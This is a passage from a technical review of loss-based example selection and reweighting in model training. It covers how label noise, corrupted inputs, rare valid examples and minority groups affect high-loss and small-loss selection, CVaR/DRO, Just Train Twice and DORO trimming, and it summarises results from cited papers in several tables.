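The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one class, and log 10, about 2.3, when it gives all ten equal probability. The formula doesn't use the recorded label, so a clear photograph of a frog gets the same score whether it is labelled "frog" or "truck", and a wrong label does not by itself raise an image's priority. With half the labels randomized, the entropy version reached an error within 1.2 times that of ordinary training, using half as many backward passes.

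When half the images were replaced by noise, selection by entropy did slightly worse than selection by loss. No class fits random pixels, so a model that hasn't memorized such an image spreads its probability over all the classes, and the entropy is close to its maximum. Selection by entropy can also favour images that fit two classes equally well. Mindermann and colleagues point out that ambiguous labels are a problem for selection by both uncertainty and loss.

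### Keeping only the top tenth

Mindermann and colleagues used a stricter rule than Selective Backprop. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they drew 320 candidates at each step and trained on the 32 with the highest scores. They trained a ResNet-18 on only half of the usual training images because they used the other half to train the reference model. The table gives the final test accuracy in percent, averaged over two to four runs. In the noisy versions, each training label had a 10% chance of being changed at random.

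| Data set | Loss | Gradient norm | Gradient norm with importance weights | Uniform selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90 | 61 | 89 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 28 | 23 | 84 | 85 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 42 | 42 | 55 | 54 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 4 | 4 | 48 | 50 |
| CINIC-10, clean | 36 | 50 | 82 | 80 |
| CINIC-10, noisy | 16 | 16 | 79 | 78 |

Wrong labels had the clearest effect on CIFAR-10. Selection by loss was the most accurate of these four methods on clean data, at 90%, but its accuracy fell to 28% with label noise. The accuracy of uniform selection fell only from 87% to 85%. Selection by learnability score reached 91% on the same noisy data.

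The batch sizes may explain why 10% noise did more damage here than 45% wrong labels did to Selective Backprop. Among 320 candidates, about 32 have a changed label, and the rule keeps 32. If the mislabelled examples have the highest losses, they fill the whole batch, and the model sees frogs with every label except "frog". If Selective Backprop kept a third of the examples, the same errors would take up at most 27% of its batches. The strict rule can partly correct itself, because once the model stops predicting "frog" for frogs, correctly labelled frogs have a high loss and return to the batch. This may be why accuracy stayed above the 10% expected from guessing.

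Even with no added noise, this strict rule for selecting by loss reached 36% accuracy on CINIC-10, compared with 80% for uniform selection. Some of the poor accuracy on the noisy versions of CINIC-10 and CIFAR-100 therefore comes from training on such a narrow part of the data, rather than from wrong labels.

Importance weighting helped on the other two data sets as well as on noisy CIFAR-10. The weighted version stayed within 2 points of uniform selection on all three, while selection by gradient norm without weights collapsed. This suggests that the damage comes from leaving the selection uncorrected rather than from using loss or gradient size. However, the weights may not fully explain the difference, because in experiments by Hu and colleagues the same method without weights did about as well as ordinary training on random labels.

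### Conflicting results on Clothing-1M

Researchers usually add label noise artificially, but Clothing-1M has natural errors. It contains about a million photographs of clothes from the web, in 14 classes, which a program labelled using keywords in the surrounding text. Two papers compared selection by training loss with uniform selection on this dataset, with different results. Mindermann and colleagues found that selection by loss gave lower accuracy, at 65% compared with 70%. *REDUCR* (Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2023) found almost the same accuracy for both, averaging 69.63% for selection by loss and 69.60% for uniform selection over five runs.

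Both papers trained on a tenth of the candidates, but they chose that tenth differently. Mindermann and colleagues always took the candidates with the highest losses. Bankes and colleagues used Loshchilov and Hutter's random draws by rank within each candidate batch. With their setting of s = 100, the share of draws that go to the top tenth is

(1 − s^(−0.1)) / (1 − s^(−1)) = 0.369 / 0.99, or about 37%.

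The bottom half of the ranking still gets about 9% of the draws. If mislabelled images made up the whole top tenth, they would fill the batch under the strict rule but only a little over a third of the batch under the random rule.

The models also differed. Mindermann and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and Bankes and colleagues the smaller ResNet-18, so the selection rule may not explain the whole disagreement. Their results on other data sets make it the most likely explanation, though. Both papers trained a ResNet-18 on CINIC-10 and CIFAR-100 without adding noise:

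| Data set | Strict top tenth | Uniform, same paper | Random draws by rank | Uniform, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 36 | 80 | 79.25 | 79.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42 | 54 | 59.77 | 57.94 |
| Clothing-1M | 65 | 70 | 69.63 | 69.60 |

The strict rule was worse than uniform selection on all three data sets. Random draws by rank roughly matched uniform selection on two and did slightly better on CIFAR-100. Some training settings differed between the papers, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points on CINIC-10. Both results on Clothing-1M are probably correct for the rule each paper tested. Neither paper found that preferring high-loss images raised average accuracy on Clothing-1M.

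### Noisy text in language-model training

The text used to train a language model has no separate labels. Each token is the label for the text before it, so the counterpart of a wrong label is a token that doesn't belong there, as in garbled text or an answer attached to the wrong question. Many tokens have a high loss only because nobody could have predicted them, while a false statement in fluent prose may have a fairly low loss.

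*DomainPilot* (2026), which covers fine-tuning, lists four things that can raise the loss on a training example: new content, noise, a difficult subject and the instability of the loss on short texts. That loss is unstable because it is an average over few tokens, so one surprising word can change it a lot. Some methods delay loss-based weighting until the model has partly adapted to the data. *DomainPilot* argues that this still doesn't show which cause raised the loss, and it uses the losses of whole domains (sources or subject areas) instead.

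Most recent work in this area weights texts instead of excluding some. Liang and colleagues tested a method that gives higher-loss examples larger weights. In the same fine-tuning experiments where selection by loss brought no clear benefit, this method scored 42.9% on the MMLU exam with Mistral-7B, compared with 39.3% for random subsets, and 45.3% with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 43.1%. With the larger Qwen3-14B, it beat a random subset on all four tests, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. These results suggest that weighting by loss can help when every example keeps some influence. They don't show that it is safe with noisy text, because the experiments added no errors to the instruction data.

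#### Raising the weights first and lowering them later

Another approach treats high loss as useful early in training and suspicious later. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) introduced a two-stage version based on a score that is high when an example has a large gradient. High-scoring examples get more weight in the first stage and less in the second. The reasoning is that large gradients drive learning in a new model but are often a sign of noise or outliers in a well-trained one.

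*ToReMi* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simplified this by using the loss and by weighting topics instead of single texts. Every 100 steps, it compares each topic's average loss with the average over all topics. During the first 4,000 of 8,000 steps, it raises a topic's weight in proportion to how far its loss is above average, up to a limit. After that, it lowers the weights of high-loss topics, but never below 0.1.

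To test the method on noisy text, Zhu and colleagues shuffled all the characters within each text on technology and trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The average score over 11 language tasks was 61.29 with ordinary training, 61.18 when the method only raised weights, and 61.52 when it raised and then lowered them. Leaving out one very small task, with 634 training examples, raises these averages to 61.9, 62.9 and 63.3.

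These results only weakly support lowering the weights later. Most of the gain in the second set of averages comes from raising the weights of high-loss topics, even though the garbled topic was probably one of them. The paper gives only one result per setting, and on clean data ordinary training had the highest average, 62.99 compared with 62.47 for the two-stage method with the same topic labels. The effect also depended on the maximum weight. On the noisy data, the two-stage method averaged 63.19 over all 11 tasks with a maximum of 10 instead of 5, but 61.24 with a maximum of 20, slightly below ordinary training.

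#### Lowering the weights of high-loss domains

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, lower the weights of high-loss domains from the end of the learning-rate warm-up onwards. Their method, LARE, keeps the mix of training text fixed and gives each domain a weight of

weight ∝ 1 / √(average loss on the domain),

scaled so that the average weight over the training tokens is 1.

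The square root comes from Li and colleagues' analysis of label noise in a simple classifier, where each label has a small probability ρ of being wrong. They proved that the classifier's lowest possible loss grows in proportion to √ρ, and that the random variation in its gradients grows with the square root of that loss. Dividing by the square root of the loss therefore keeps a noisy domain from adding more random variation to the updates than a clean one. They present this as motivation for the formula, not as an exact law for language models.

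They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge text for every token of mathematics. Compared with equal weights, LARE raised the MMLU score from 31.40 to 32.24, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.67 to 39.80. In a longer run on 240 billion tokens that included code, LARE raised the average score over five tests by 7.84 points.

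It is unclear how much of this gain is related to noise. After the warm-up, LARE gave mathematics about 2.3 times the weight of knowledge text, which implies that the loss on knowledge text was roughly five times as high. Fixing the weight of mathematics at twice that of knowledge text gave similar scores, 32.27 and 38.59, so the model may have improved mainly because mathematics had more weight. LARE also gives every text in a domain the same weight, so it cannot give a garbled page less influence than a correct page from the same domain.

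## Outliers, corrupted inputs and hard but valid examples

Some examples whose loss stays high are mislabelled, but others are correct and worth learning. The effect of extra training on high-loss examples therefore depends on why their loss is high and on the inputs the model will receive in use.

### Five kinds of high-loss example

A mislabelled example combines an ordinary input with a wrong label. SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, contains the sentence "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" with the label "negative". *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) reports this error and several similar ones. More training on such a sentence tends to lower accuracy on new sentences. The model either learns a false association or memorizes an exception that complicates its decision boundary, the line where its prediction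 changes class.

An ambiguous example fits more than one label. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* points out that the sweater and knitwear classes in Clothing-1M overlap. A photograph of a knitted sweater, for example, belongs in both. Training on such images at first teaches the model to divide its probability between the two classes. Further training can only teach it to memorize which label each image was given.

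A corrupted input has the right label but is damaged, like a photograph of a frog pixelated beyond recognition. Training on it helps only if the inputs the model receives in use have the same kind of damage. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, selecting more corrupted inputs for training raised the error on clean test images.

A valid outlier is a genuine but unusual example, such as a photo of a frog taken from below through the glass of a tank. More training on it helps with similar test inputs but does little for the rest. If one test image in a thousand is of this kind, raising accuracy on those images from 0 to 100% would raise average accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

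A valid example near the decision boundary resembles another class but has one correct label, like a husky that looks much like a wolf. An expert could determine that label, which distinguishes the example from an ambiguous one. More training on it usually helps the model learn where one class ends and the other begins. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2023) warns that discarding hard examples can keep a classifier from fully learning the true boundary.

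Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, define three of these kinds mathematically. Let P(x) be the distribution of inputs and P(y | x) the probability of each label given the input:

- Mislabelled examples have the usual P(x) but a different P(y | x).
- Corrupted inputs keep the usual P(y | x) but lie where P(x) is zero, so the normal process that generates the data would never produce them.
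- Valid outliers lie where P(x) is small but above zero.

Seedat and colleagues call valid outliers "atypical" and use "outlier" only for inputs that the process that normally generates the data would never produce. They recommend considering removing outliers but keeping atypical examples, and perhaps collecting more of the latter. Which group an input belongs to depends on where people will use the model. A blurred photograph is a corrupted input for a model that will only process studio pictures, but a valid one for a model in a phone app.

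Researchers had rarely tested whether scoring methods can distinguish outliers, corrupted inputs and hard but valid examples. Seedat and colleagues reviewed published methods, including the learnability score, and found no quantitative test of how well any of them identified atypical examples.

### What the current loss cannot separate

A rule that uses only the current loss gives every example with the same loss the same chance of selection. Let s(ℓ) be that chance at loss ℓ, and suppose the pool contains M(ℓ) mislabelled examples and V(ℓ) rare valid ones with this loss. On average, the rule selects s(ℓ) × M(ℓ) of the mislabelled examples and s(ℓ) × V(ℓ) of the rare ones. The ratio between them is

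M(ℓ) / V(ℓ),

whatever s(ℓ) is. Suppose 200 mislabelled examples and 40 rare valid ones have a loss of 3. A rule that selects half of the examples at this loss trains on 100 errors and 20 rare examples. A rule that selects a tenth trains on 20 errors and 4 rare examples. Both get five errors for every rare example, and random selection at that loss would get the same ratio.

Selection can still be based on a particular range of losses. If most mislabelled examples had losses above 4 and most rare ones had losses between 2 and 4, selecting examples in the lower of these ranges would favour the rare ones, while always selecting the highest losses would favour the mislabelled ones. This works only to the extent that the two groups differ in loss.

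The gradient norm contains slightly more information than the loss, but selecting examples with high gradient norms tends to favour mislabelled examples over unusual valid ones. Suppose a model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05 for two images in a ten-class data set, so both have a loss of 3.0. For the first image, the model puts the other 0.95 on a single class, as it often does when a clear photograph has a wrong label. For the second, it spreads the 0.95 evenly over the other nine classes, as it might for a strange but valid image. Katharopoulos and Fleuret's score is about 1.34 for the first image and 1.00 for the second, so selecting the higher score favours the image that is more likely to be mislabelled. Selecting the lower score wouldn't solve the problem either, because a model can also be confidently wrong about a correctly labelled image of a rare frog.

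### Information that can separate errors from valid examples

A selection rule needs information beyond the loss to treat two examples with equal loss differently. Each source of that information depends on an assumption that can fail for rare examples.

An example's training history is the easiest evidence to collect about whether its label is wrong. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* counts how often the model's prediction has disagreed with the recorded label. This count identified correct labels better than the current loss did, and it kept working after the model had memorized the wrong labels, because memorization doesn't erase earlier disagreements. The method assumes that models learn correct labels before they memorize wrong ones. Rare valid examples may also take a long time to learn, so the count could mistake them for mislabeled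 ones. The method also needs more than one pass over the data, since a single pass provides no history.

A second source is an example's position in feature space. The last hidden layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, and inputs that the network treats as similar end up close together. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* accepts a label if the model's prediction matches it closely enough, or if this is true of the example's nearest neighbours. It treats an image as belonging to none of the classes if the predictions for two altered versions of it disagree strongly. The method assumes that the features already group inputs by their true class and that a valid example has suitable neighbours, which an isolated valid outlier may not have.

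Training on separate data can also show whether a label is predictable, which is how the reference model in the learnability score works. Maini and colleagues instead trained one network on half of the data until it predicted every given label, then continued training it on the other half. They measured how long the network took to forget each example in the first half, meaning that it stopped predicting the given label. With 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 wrong, the network quickly forgot the mislabelled images. Ranking images from first to last forgotten placed a random mislabelled image ahead of a random correctly labelled one 94% of the time, compared with 58% to 90% for measures from the first round of training.

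In a test on synthetic data, the network forgot rare examples more slowly than mislabelled ones and never forgot examples that were hard but common. This is probably because the second half of the data contains many correct examples that contradict a wrong label, but few or none that contradict a rare valid one. The method assumes that both halves cover the same classes and that most of their labels are right. It also requires two full rounds of training, so it is better suited to cleaning a data set before training than to scoring candidates at every training step.

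Finally, researchers can use trusted labels to train a detector of label errors. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* tested a detector called L2D, which was trained on a version of CIFAR-100 with 30% label noise. With 20% random label errors, L2D raised the accuracy of an image classifier from 61.4% to 71.1%. With 40% systematic errors, it raised accuracy only from 45.7% to 47.9%, while a method based on low loss reached 65.3%. Trusted data therefore help little unless they resemble the errors and the valid rare cases in the data to be cleaned.

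### A test with manufactured hard examples

In real data, nobody knows exactly which examples are hard but correct. Forouzesh and Thiran therefore made their own from TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. They gave each class one of five levels of hardness and one of five levels of label noise, with eight classes for each combination. The noise ranged from no random labels to 40%. They built three versions of the data, each with a different kind of hardness:

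- Imbalance: each level had half as many images per class as the one before, so the hardest classes had a sixteenth as many as the easiest.
- Diversity: every class had the same number of images, but in the easiest classes only a sixteenth of them were distinct photographs. The rest were altered copies, for example rotated or flipped.
- Closeness to the boundary: small changes to the pixels moved images towards the decision boundary of an accurate classifier, and only images whose predicted class stayed the same remained in the data.

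They then trained networks and compared nine measures. As hardness or label noise increased, loss at the end of training rose and the model's confidence fell. Eight of the nine measures, including these two and total loss over training, responded the same way to noise and to at least one kind of hardness. The exception was *static centroid distance*, which Forouzesh and Thiran introduced and which rose with noise but not with hardness.

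The static centroid distance is the distance in feature space between an example and the average of all examples with the same recorded label. It is measured when training accuracy first reaches 50%. At that point, hard images have usually begun to move towards the rest of their class, while an image of a dog labelled "cat" is still far from most cats.

Forouzesh and Thiran combined this distance with accuracy over training, the share of epochs in which the model predicted the recorded label. They modelled the data as three overlapping bell-shaped clusters (a Gaussian mixture model) and discarded the cluster with low accuracy and a large distance. The table compares their method with four simpler ones. "Removed" is the percentage of wrong labels that each method discarded, and "kept" is the percentage of correctly labelled images at the hardest level that it kept.

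| Method | Imbalance: removed | Imbalance: kept | Diversity: removed | Diversity: kept | Boundary: removed | Boundary: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss, split at the median | 69 | 3 | 73 | 38 | 82 | 46 |
| Accuracy over training, split at the median | 88 | 0.3 | 90 | 41 | 99 | 59 |
| Final loss, mixture model | 10 | 57 | 34 | 66 | 22 | 79 |
| Total loss over training, mixture model | 52 | 12 | 63 | 69 | 97 | 70 |
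| Accuracy and centroid distance, mixture model | 46 | 61 | 43 | 68 | 68 | 77 |

The largest failures occurred when images were hard because they were rare. Discarding the half of the images with the highest final loss kept only 3% of the hard images in the imbalanced data, whereas discarding a random half would have kept about 50%. Selecting by total loss over training worked well for the other two kinds of hardness but kept only 12% of the hard images when their classes were small. The two-feature method kept 61% of them but also left more than half of the wrong labels in the data.

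Networks trained on the filtered data show the same pattern. On the imbalanced data, test accuracy was 34.9% with the two-feature method, 30.3% with total loss and 25.8% with the median split on final loss. On the other two versions, total loss did slightly better than the two-feature method, by 0.2 and 0.9 points, so the extra feature mattered mainly for rare classes.

The exact percentages need some caution, because Forouzesh and Thiran report different ones in a separate comparison on imbalanced data. There, the two-feature method removed 58% of the wrong labels and kept 47% of the hard images, instead of 46% and 61%. The accuracy comparisons don't include a network trained on the unfiltered data, so they rank the filters but don't show whether filtering helped. All the methods filter the data once, so the results are only indirect evidence about online selection.

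### Tracking confidence instead of loss

*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* uses the direction in which predictions are moving. For each example, the method tracks the gap between the model's probability for the recorded label and its probability for every other class c:

gap(c, t) = p(recorded label at epoch t) − p(c at epoch t).

If every gap tends to grow, the method accepts the label as probably correct, even if the loss is still high.

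The reasoning is that correctly labelled images of the same class produce gradients that point in similar directions and add up, while the gradients from randomly mislabelled images point in many directions and partly cancel out. Early in training, the model's confidence therefore tends to rise fastest for the true class, whatever the recorded label. For images of cats labelled "dog", confidence in "cat" rose slightly faster than confidence in "dog".

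The method checks for growth with the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every pair of epochs and subtracts the number of decreases from the number of increases. Suppose that for a frog photograph, the model's output for "frog" minus its output for "bird" is −0.60, −0.55, −0.50, −0.52 and −0.40 over five epochs. The loss is high because the model still rates "bird" higher, but the difference increases in nine of the ten pairs and decreases in one, for a score of 8. With only five epochs, a score of 8 is not significant at the method's default 1% level. In the experiments, selection began after 30 epochs of ordinary training.

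Confidence tracking adds examples to those that another method has selected. On CIFAR-100, with four kinds of label noise, adding it to a mixture model based on loss raised the average share of correct labels selected from 69.3% to 82.4%. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.4% with 20% random errors, and from 65.3% to 68.8% with 40% systematic errors. The extra images included clocks with unusual designs and rockets at different stages of launch, which suggests that the method recovered valid but less typical examples.

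The theory assumes that correct labels are more common than any particular wrong one and that similar examples reinforce each other, so it probably works less well for an image with few others like it. The paper acknowledges that selection methods may treat uncommon items as noise, but it doesn't measure accuracy on rare groups. The test may also have too little history to use if a model memorizes wrong labels within the first few epochs.

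The experiments combined confidence tracking with methods meant to avoid label errors, not with high-loss selection. A high-loss rule could use the same test by setting aside examples whose gaps aren't growing and then ranking the rest by loss.

### Why preferring low loss also fails

Training on the examples with the lowest losses, known as small-loss selection, is a common way to avoid wrong labels. In *Co-teaching*, two networks each pick the lowest-loss examples in a batch and pass them to the other network for training. After a warm-up, each network drops a share of the batch equal to the estimated share of wrong labels, so with an estimate of 20% it keeps 80%.

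Small-loss selection can work very well when the classes are of similar size. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods for training on noisy labels. On PathMNIST, a fairly balanced set of tissue images in nine classes, half of the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image. Co-teaching averaged 86.5% accuracy over the last five epochs, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training.

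The results were very different on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images with 7,008 training examples in seven classes, one of which is much larger than the others. Ma and colleagues changed an average of 20% of the labels, using a trained model to choose wrong labels that were plausible for each image. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class but, early in training, discarded every correctly labelled image of two minority classes. Its accuracy on both was zero. Its overall accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training.

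Co-teaching discarded the two classes because their correctly labelled images had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the whole data set. In the largest class, correctly labelled images had much lower losses than mislabelled ones. The rule therefore couldn't exclude the errors without also excluding the two classes. Small classes are easy to discard this way because, with 20% noise, Co-teaching drops about 26 images from each batch of 128, while a class that makes up 1% of the data contributes only about one.

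Small-loss selection also lacks the partial self-correction of high-loss selection. When a small-loss rule skips a high-loss example, the model does not train on it, so its loss is likely to stay high and the rule keeps skipping it.

Higher average accuracy can hide losses in smaller classes. With 50% noise on DermaMNIST, Co-teaching reached 65.7% overall, compared with 55.4% for ordinary training, but it was less accurate than ordinary training in most classes other than the largest. The problem also occurs with natural label errors. On DRTiD, a set of eye images that community health workers graded for severity of diabetic eye disease, Co-teaching failed completely on the last two of the five grades, presumably the most severe.

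In *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured how far small-loss selection can exclude rare classes. They removed 99% of the images of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, so these digits made up about 1% of the remaining data, then added systematic label errors. With 10% noise, these five digits made up only 0.09% of the labels that Co-teaching selected, an enrichment factor of roughly 0.1.

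Xia and colleagues argue that a large loss can mean either that the label is wrong or that the example belongs to an underrepresented group and hasn't had enough training yet. To distinguish the two, their method gives neglected examples a trial. It ranks examples by

average recent loss − bonus,

and selects those with the lowest result. In one version of the method, the bonus is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the method has recently selected the example. If the loss falls after a few selections, the example can stay in the training set without the bonus. The bonus has to be small, because mislabelled examples also receive it and the model can eventually memorize them.

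This method raised the rare digits' share of the selected labels from 0.09% to 0.60%, still below their share of the data. Its test accuracy was nearly 30 points higher than that of the other selection methods. On ordinary MNIST with 20% systematic errors, its advantage over Co-teaching was less than one point. Trying neglected examples therefore helped mainly when some classes were rare.

Another remedy is to use a separate selection threshold for each class. Ma and colleagues added this to DISC, which selects examples by the model's confidence in their labels. They also changed the loss function and softened the labels at the start of training. Together, these changes raised accuracy on DRTiD from 45.2% to 57.2%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the thresholds. A separate threshold can protect a small class, but not a rare species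 within the class "frog", because all frogs share one threshold.

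## Underrepresented groups when high-loss examples are preferred

High-loss selection tends to give rare groups more training, whereas small-loss selection can almost completely exclude rare classes. Models usually learn rare groups later than common ones, so losses on rare groups stay high for longer. Whether the extra training makes the model more accurate on them depends on what else has a high loss, and on how much the model can learn from a few examples.

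### Why rare groups have high losses

Under uniform selection, a rare group contributes few examples to each batch, and the model may learn a shortcut that works for most other examples but fails for that group. For example, the task in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training data appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can classify most images correctly from the background alone. This shortcut fails for waterbirds on land, which make up only 1.2% of the training images.

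In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a model on these images for a limited number of epochs and collected the training images it still got wrong. The errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land but hardly any landbirds on land. On three other data sets, the model misclassified between 67% and 97% of the training examples in the group with the lowest accuracy. These results fit the idea that models learn rare groups later, but each comes from a single point in training and so doesn't show when the model learned each group.

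### Conditional value at risk

There is also a mathematical argument for high-loss selection. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. Suppose five of ten examples have losses of 4.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the other five each have a loss of 0.1. At α = 0.2, the CVaR is the average of the two highest losses, (4.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 3.0.

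No group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data can have an average loss above the CVaR. In the example, no two losses can average more than 3.0, because the two highest average exactly that, and a larger group would have to include lower losses. This holds even if nobody knows which examples belong to which group. For a smaller group, with a share p of the data, the limit is looser:

average loss of the group ≤ (α / p) × CVaR.

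At α = 10%, the average loss of a 1% group could be up to ten times the CVaR.

Minimizing the CVaR is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the worst case among many possible changes to the mix of data. CVaR allows any change that gives no example more than 1/α times its usual weight. The worst case gives this maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses and none to the rest.

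Keeping the q highest-loss examples out of s candidates approximately minimizes the CVaR at α = q/s, because the average gradient over the selected examples is the gradient of the candidate batch's CVaR at that level. For example, keeping the top tenth approximately minimizes the CVaR at α = 10%. The approximation improves as the candidate batch grows. Importance weighting would undo the emphasis on high-loss examples, because it restores the ordinary average loss.

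The limit applies to training losses, not to accuracy on new examples. A large network can fit almost every training example, which brings the CVaR close to zero, and still misclassify new photographs of waterbirds on land.

### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues' method has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it misclassifies, known as the error set.
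2. Train a new model on all the data, but repeat each example in the error set a fixed number of times per epoch.

Unlike online selection, the method chooses the examples once and never drops the others, so its results are indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds and three other data sets:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognize blond hair. Few of the blond people are men.
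- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.
- CivilComments contains online comments, and the task is to recognize toxic ones. The groups depend on the label and on which demographic identities a comment mentions.

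The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column gives the worst group's enrichment factor in the error set. Group DRO, included for comparison, uses the group label of every training example to minimize the worst group's loss.

| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | E in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
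| CelebA | 47.2 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 10.4 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 2.2 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 8.7 |

Compared with ordinary training, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The smallest gain was on MultiNLI, where the error set was also least enriched in worst-group examples. CVaR, the closest of these methods to online high-loss selection, helped much less on every data set. On CivilComments, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well as group DRO, so a gain as large as Just Train Twice's doesn't require searching for high-loss examples there.

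Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training data, but it needs them for a validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, accuracy on the worst group fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. However, small labelled validation sets of 119 images for Waterbirds and 993 for CelebA gave about the same results as the full ones.

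### When high loss indicates a minority group

In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) ranked held-out images from Waterbirds and CelebA by their loss under an ordinary trained model. As they narrowed their selection from a class to the images with the highest loss, the minority group made up a larger share of the selection.

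They then retrained the last layer of the model on equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images from each class. This raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.4% to 85.3% on CelebA, without using group labels, even for validation. The low-loss images matter because they represent the majority groups, and a rule that keeps only the highest-loss images lacks this balance.

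High loss is a much weaker sign of a minority group when the shortcut is less reliable. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 70% to 100% of the training images. They retrained the last layer on low-loss images that the model had classified correctly and an equal number of misclassified images, chosen either by highest loss or at random.

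When the background matched the label in 90% of images, choosing the highest-loss examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 80.4% for choosing at random. When it matched in 70%, choosing the highest-loss examples gave 79.7%, compared with 84.7% for random choice and 84.4% for ordinary training. The model relies less on the background when the background is a less reliable predictor of the label, so more of the model's errors have other causes.

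### When bad data fill the high-loss slice

The CVaR argument treats every example as valid. If a fraction ε of the data is mislabelled or corrupted and has the highest losses, its share of the worst fraction α is

ε / α, or 100% if ε is larger than α.

Suppose a rare group makes up 10% of the data, so a designer sets α to 10% to protect it, and errors outside the group make up another 8%. Those errors may then fill up to 80% of the emphasized data. In that case, at most a fifth of the rare group would be emphasized, and the group would make up at most 20% of the emphasized data, compared with 10% of the full data.

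A smaller α makes this worse. At α = 5%, the emphasized data could all be errors. At α = 20%, errors would make up at most 40% of the emphasized data, leaving room for the whole group, but the limit on the loss of any group smaller than 20% would not be useful unless the CVaR became very low. Protecting a small group therefore requires data with an error rate well below the group's share.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) showed how sensitive these methods are to such data. The experiment used COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, with 5,049 training records and four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. It compared three ways of training a small network: ordinary training, CVaR, and χ²-DRO, a related method that weights examples by how far their loss exceeds a threshold.

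On the original data, both DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. Their accuracy also jumped up and down from epoch to epoch while their training objectives fell steadily, so the instability didn't come from a failure to minimize the objective.

Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this four more times, each time with a new model. After these 1,000 records were removed, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data made both methods inaccurate and unstable again, while ordinary training got only slightly worse.

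Some of the removed records were probably correct. The best models predicted reoffending correctly only about 69% of the time, so even a good model must get many correctly labeled records wrong. The removal therefore shows that DRO performs poorly when outcomes are unpredictable, whether or not the labels are wrong. The flipped labels are more direct evidence about the effect of errors.

### Trimming the highest losses

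Zhai and colleagues' remedy, also called DORO, sorts the examples in each training batch by loss, drops a fraction ε with the highest losses, and applies CVaR or χ²-DRO to the rest. Training still emphasizes high-loss examples, but not the most extreme ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with the best settings for each method.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
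| Ordinary training | 68.83 | 53.94 | 64.62 |
| CVaR | 68.22 | 66.44 | 63.90 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.11 | 72.17 | 68.00 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.32 | 67.76 | 65.55 |
| χ²-DRO with trimming | 69.22 | 68.33 | 67.19 |

Without trimming, CVaR was better than ordinary training only on CelebA. Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. It also made CVaR more stable on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy still varied about twice as much from epoch to epoch as with ordinary training. Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose the best epoch, which somewhat favours all the methods.

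Trimming the highest-loss examples can remove the group it should protect. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the training data. If its members had the highest losses, a trim of 1% could remove all of them, and a trim of 0.5% could remove about 60%. In one experiment, worst-group accuracy rose as the trim grew to 0.5%, then fell with larger trims. Zhai and colleagues suggest that about 0.5% of the data is noise. Larger trims probably removed valid rare examples, but the accuracy figures can't confirm this.

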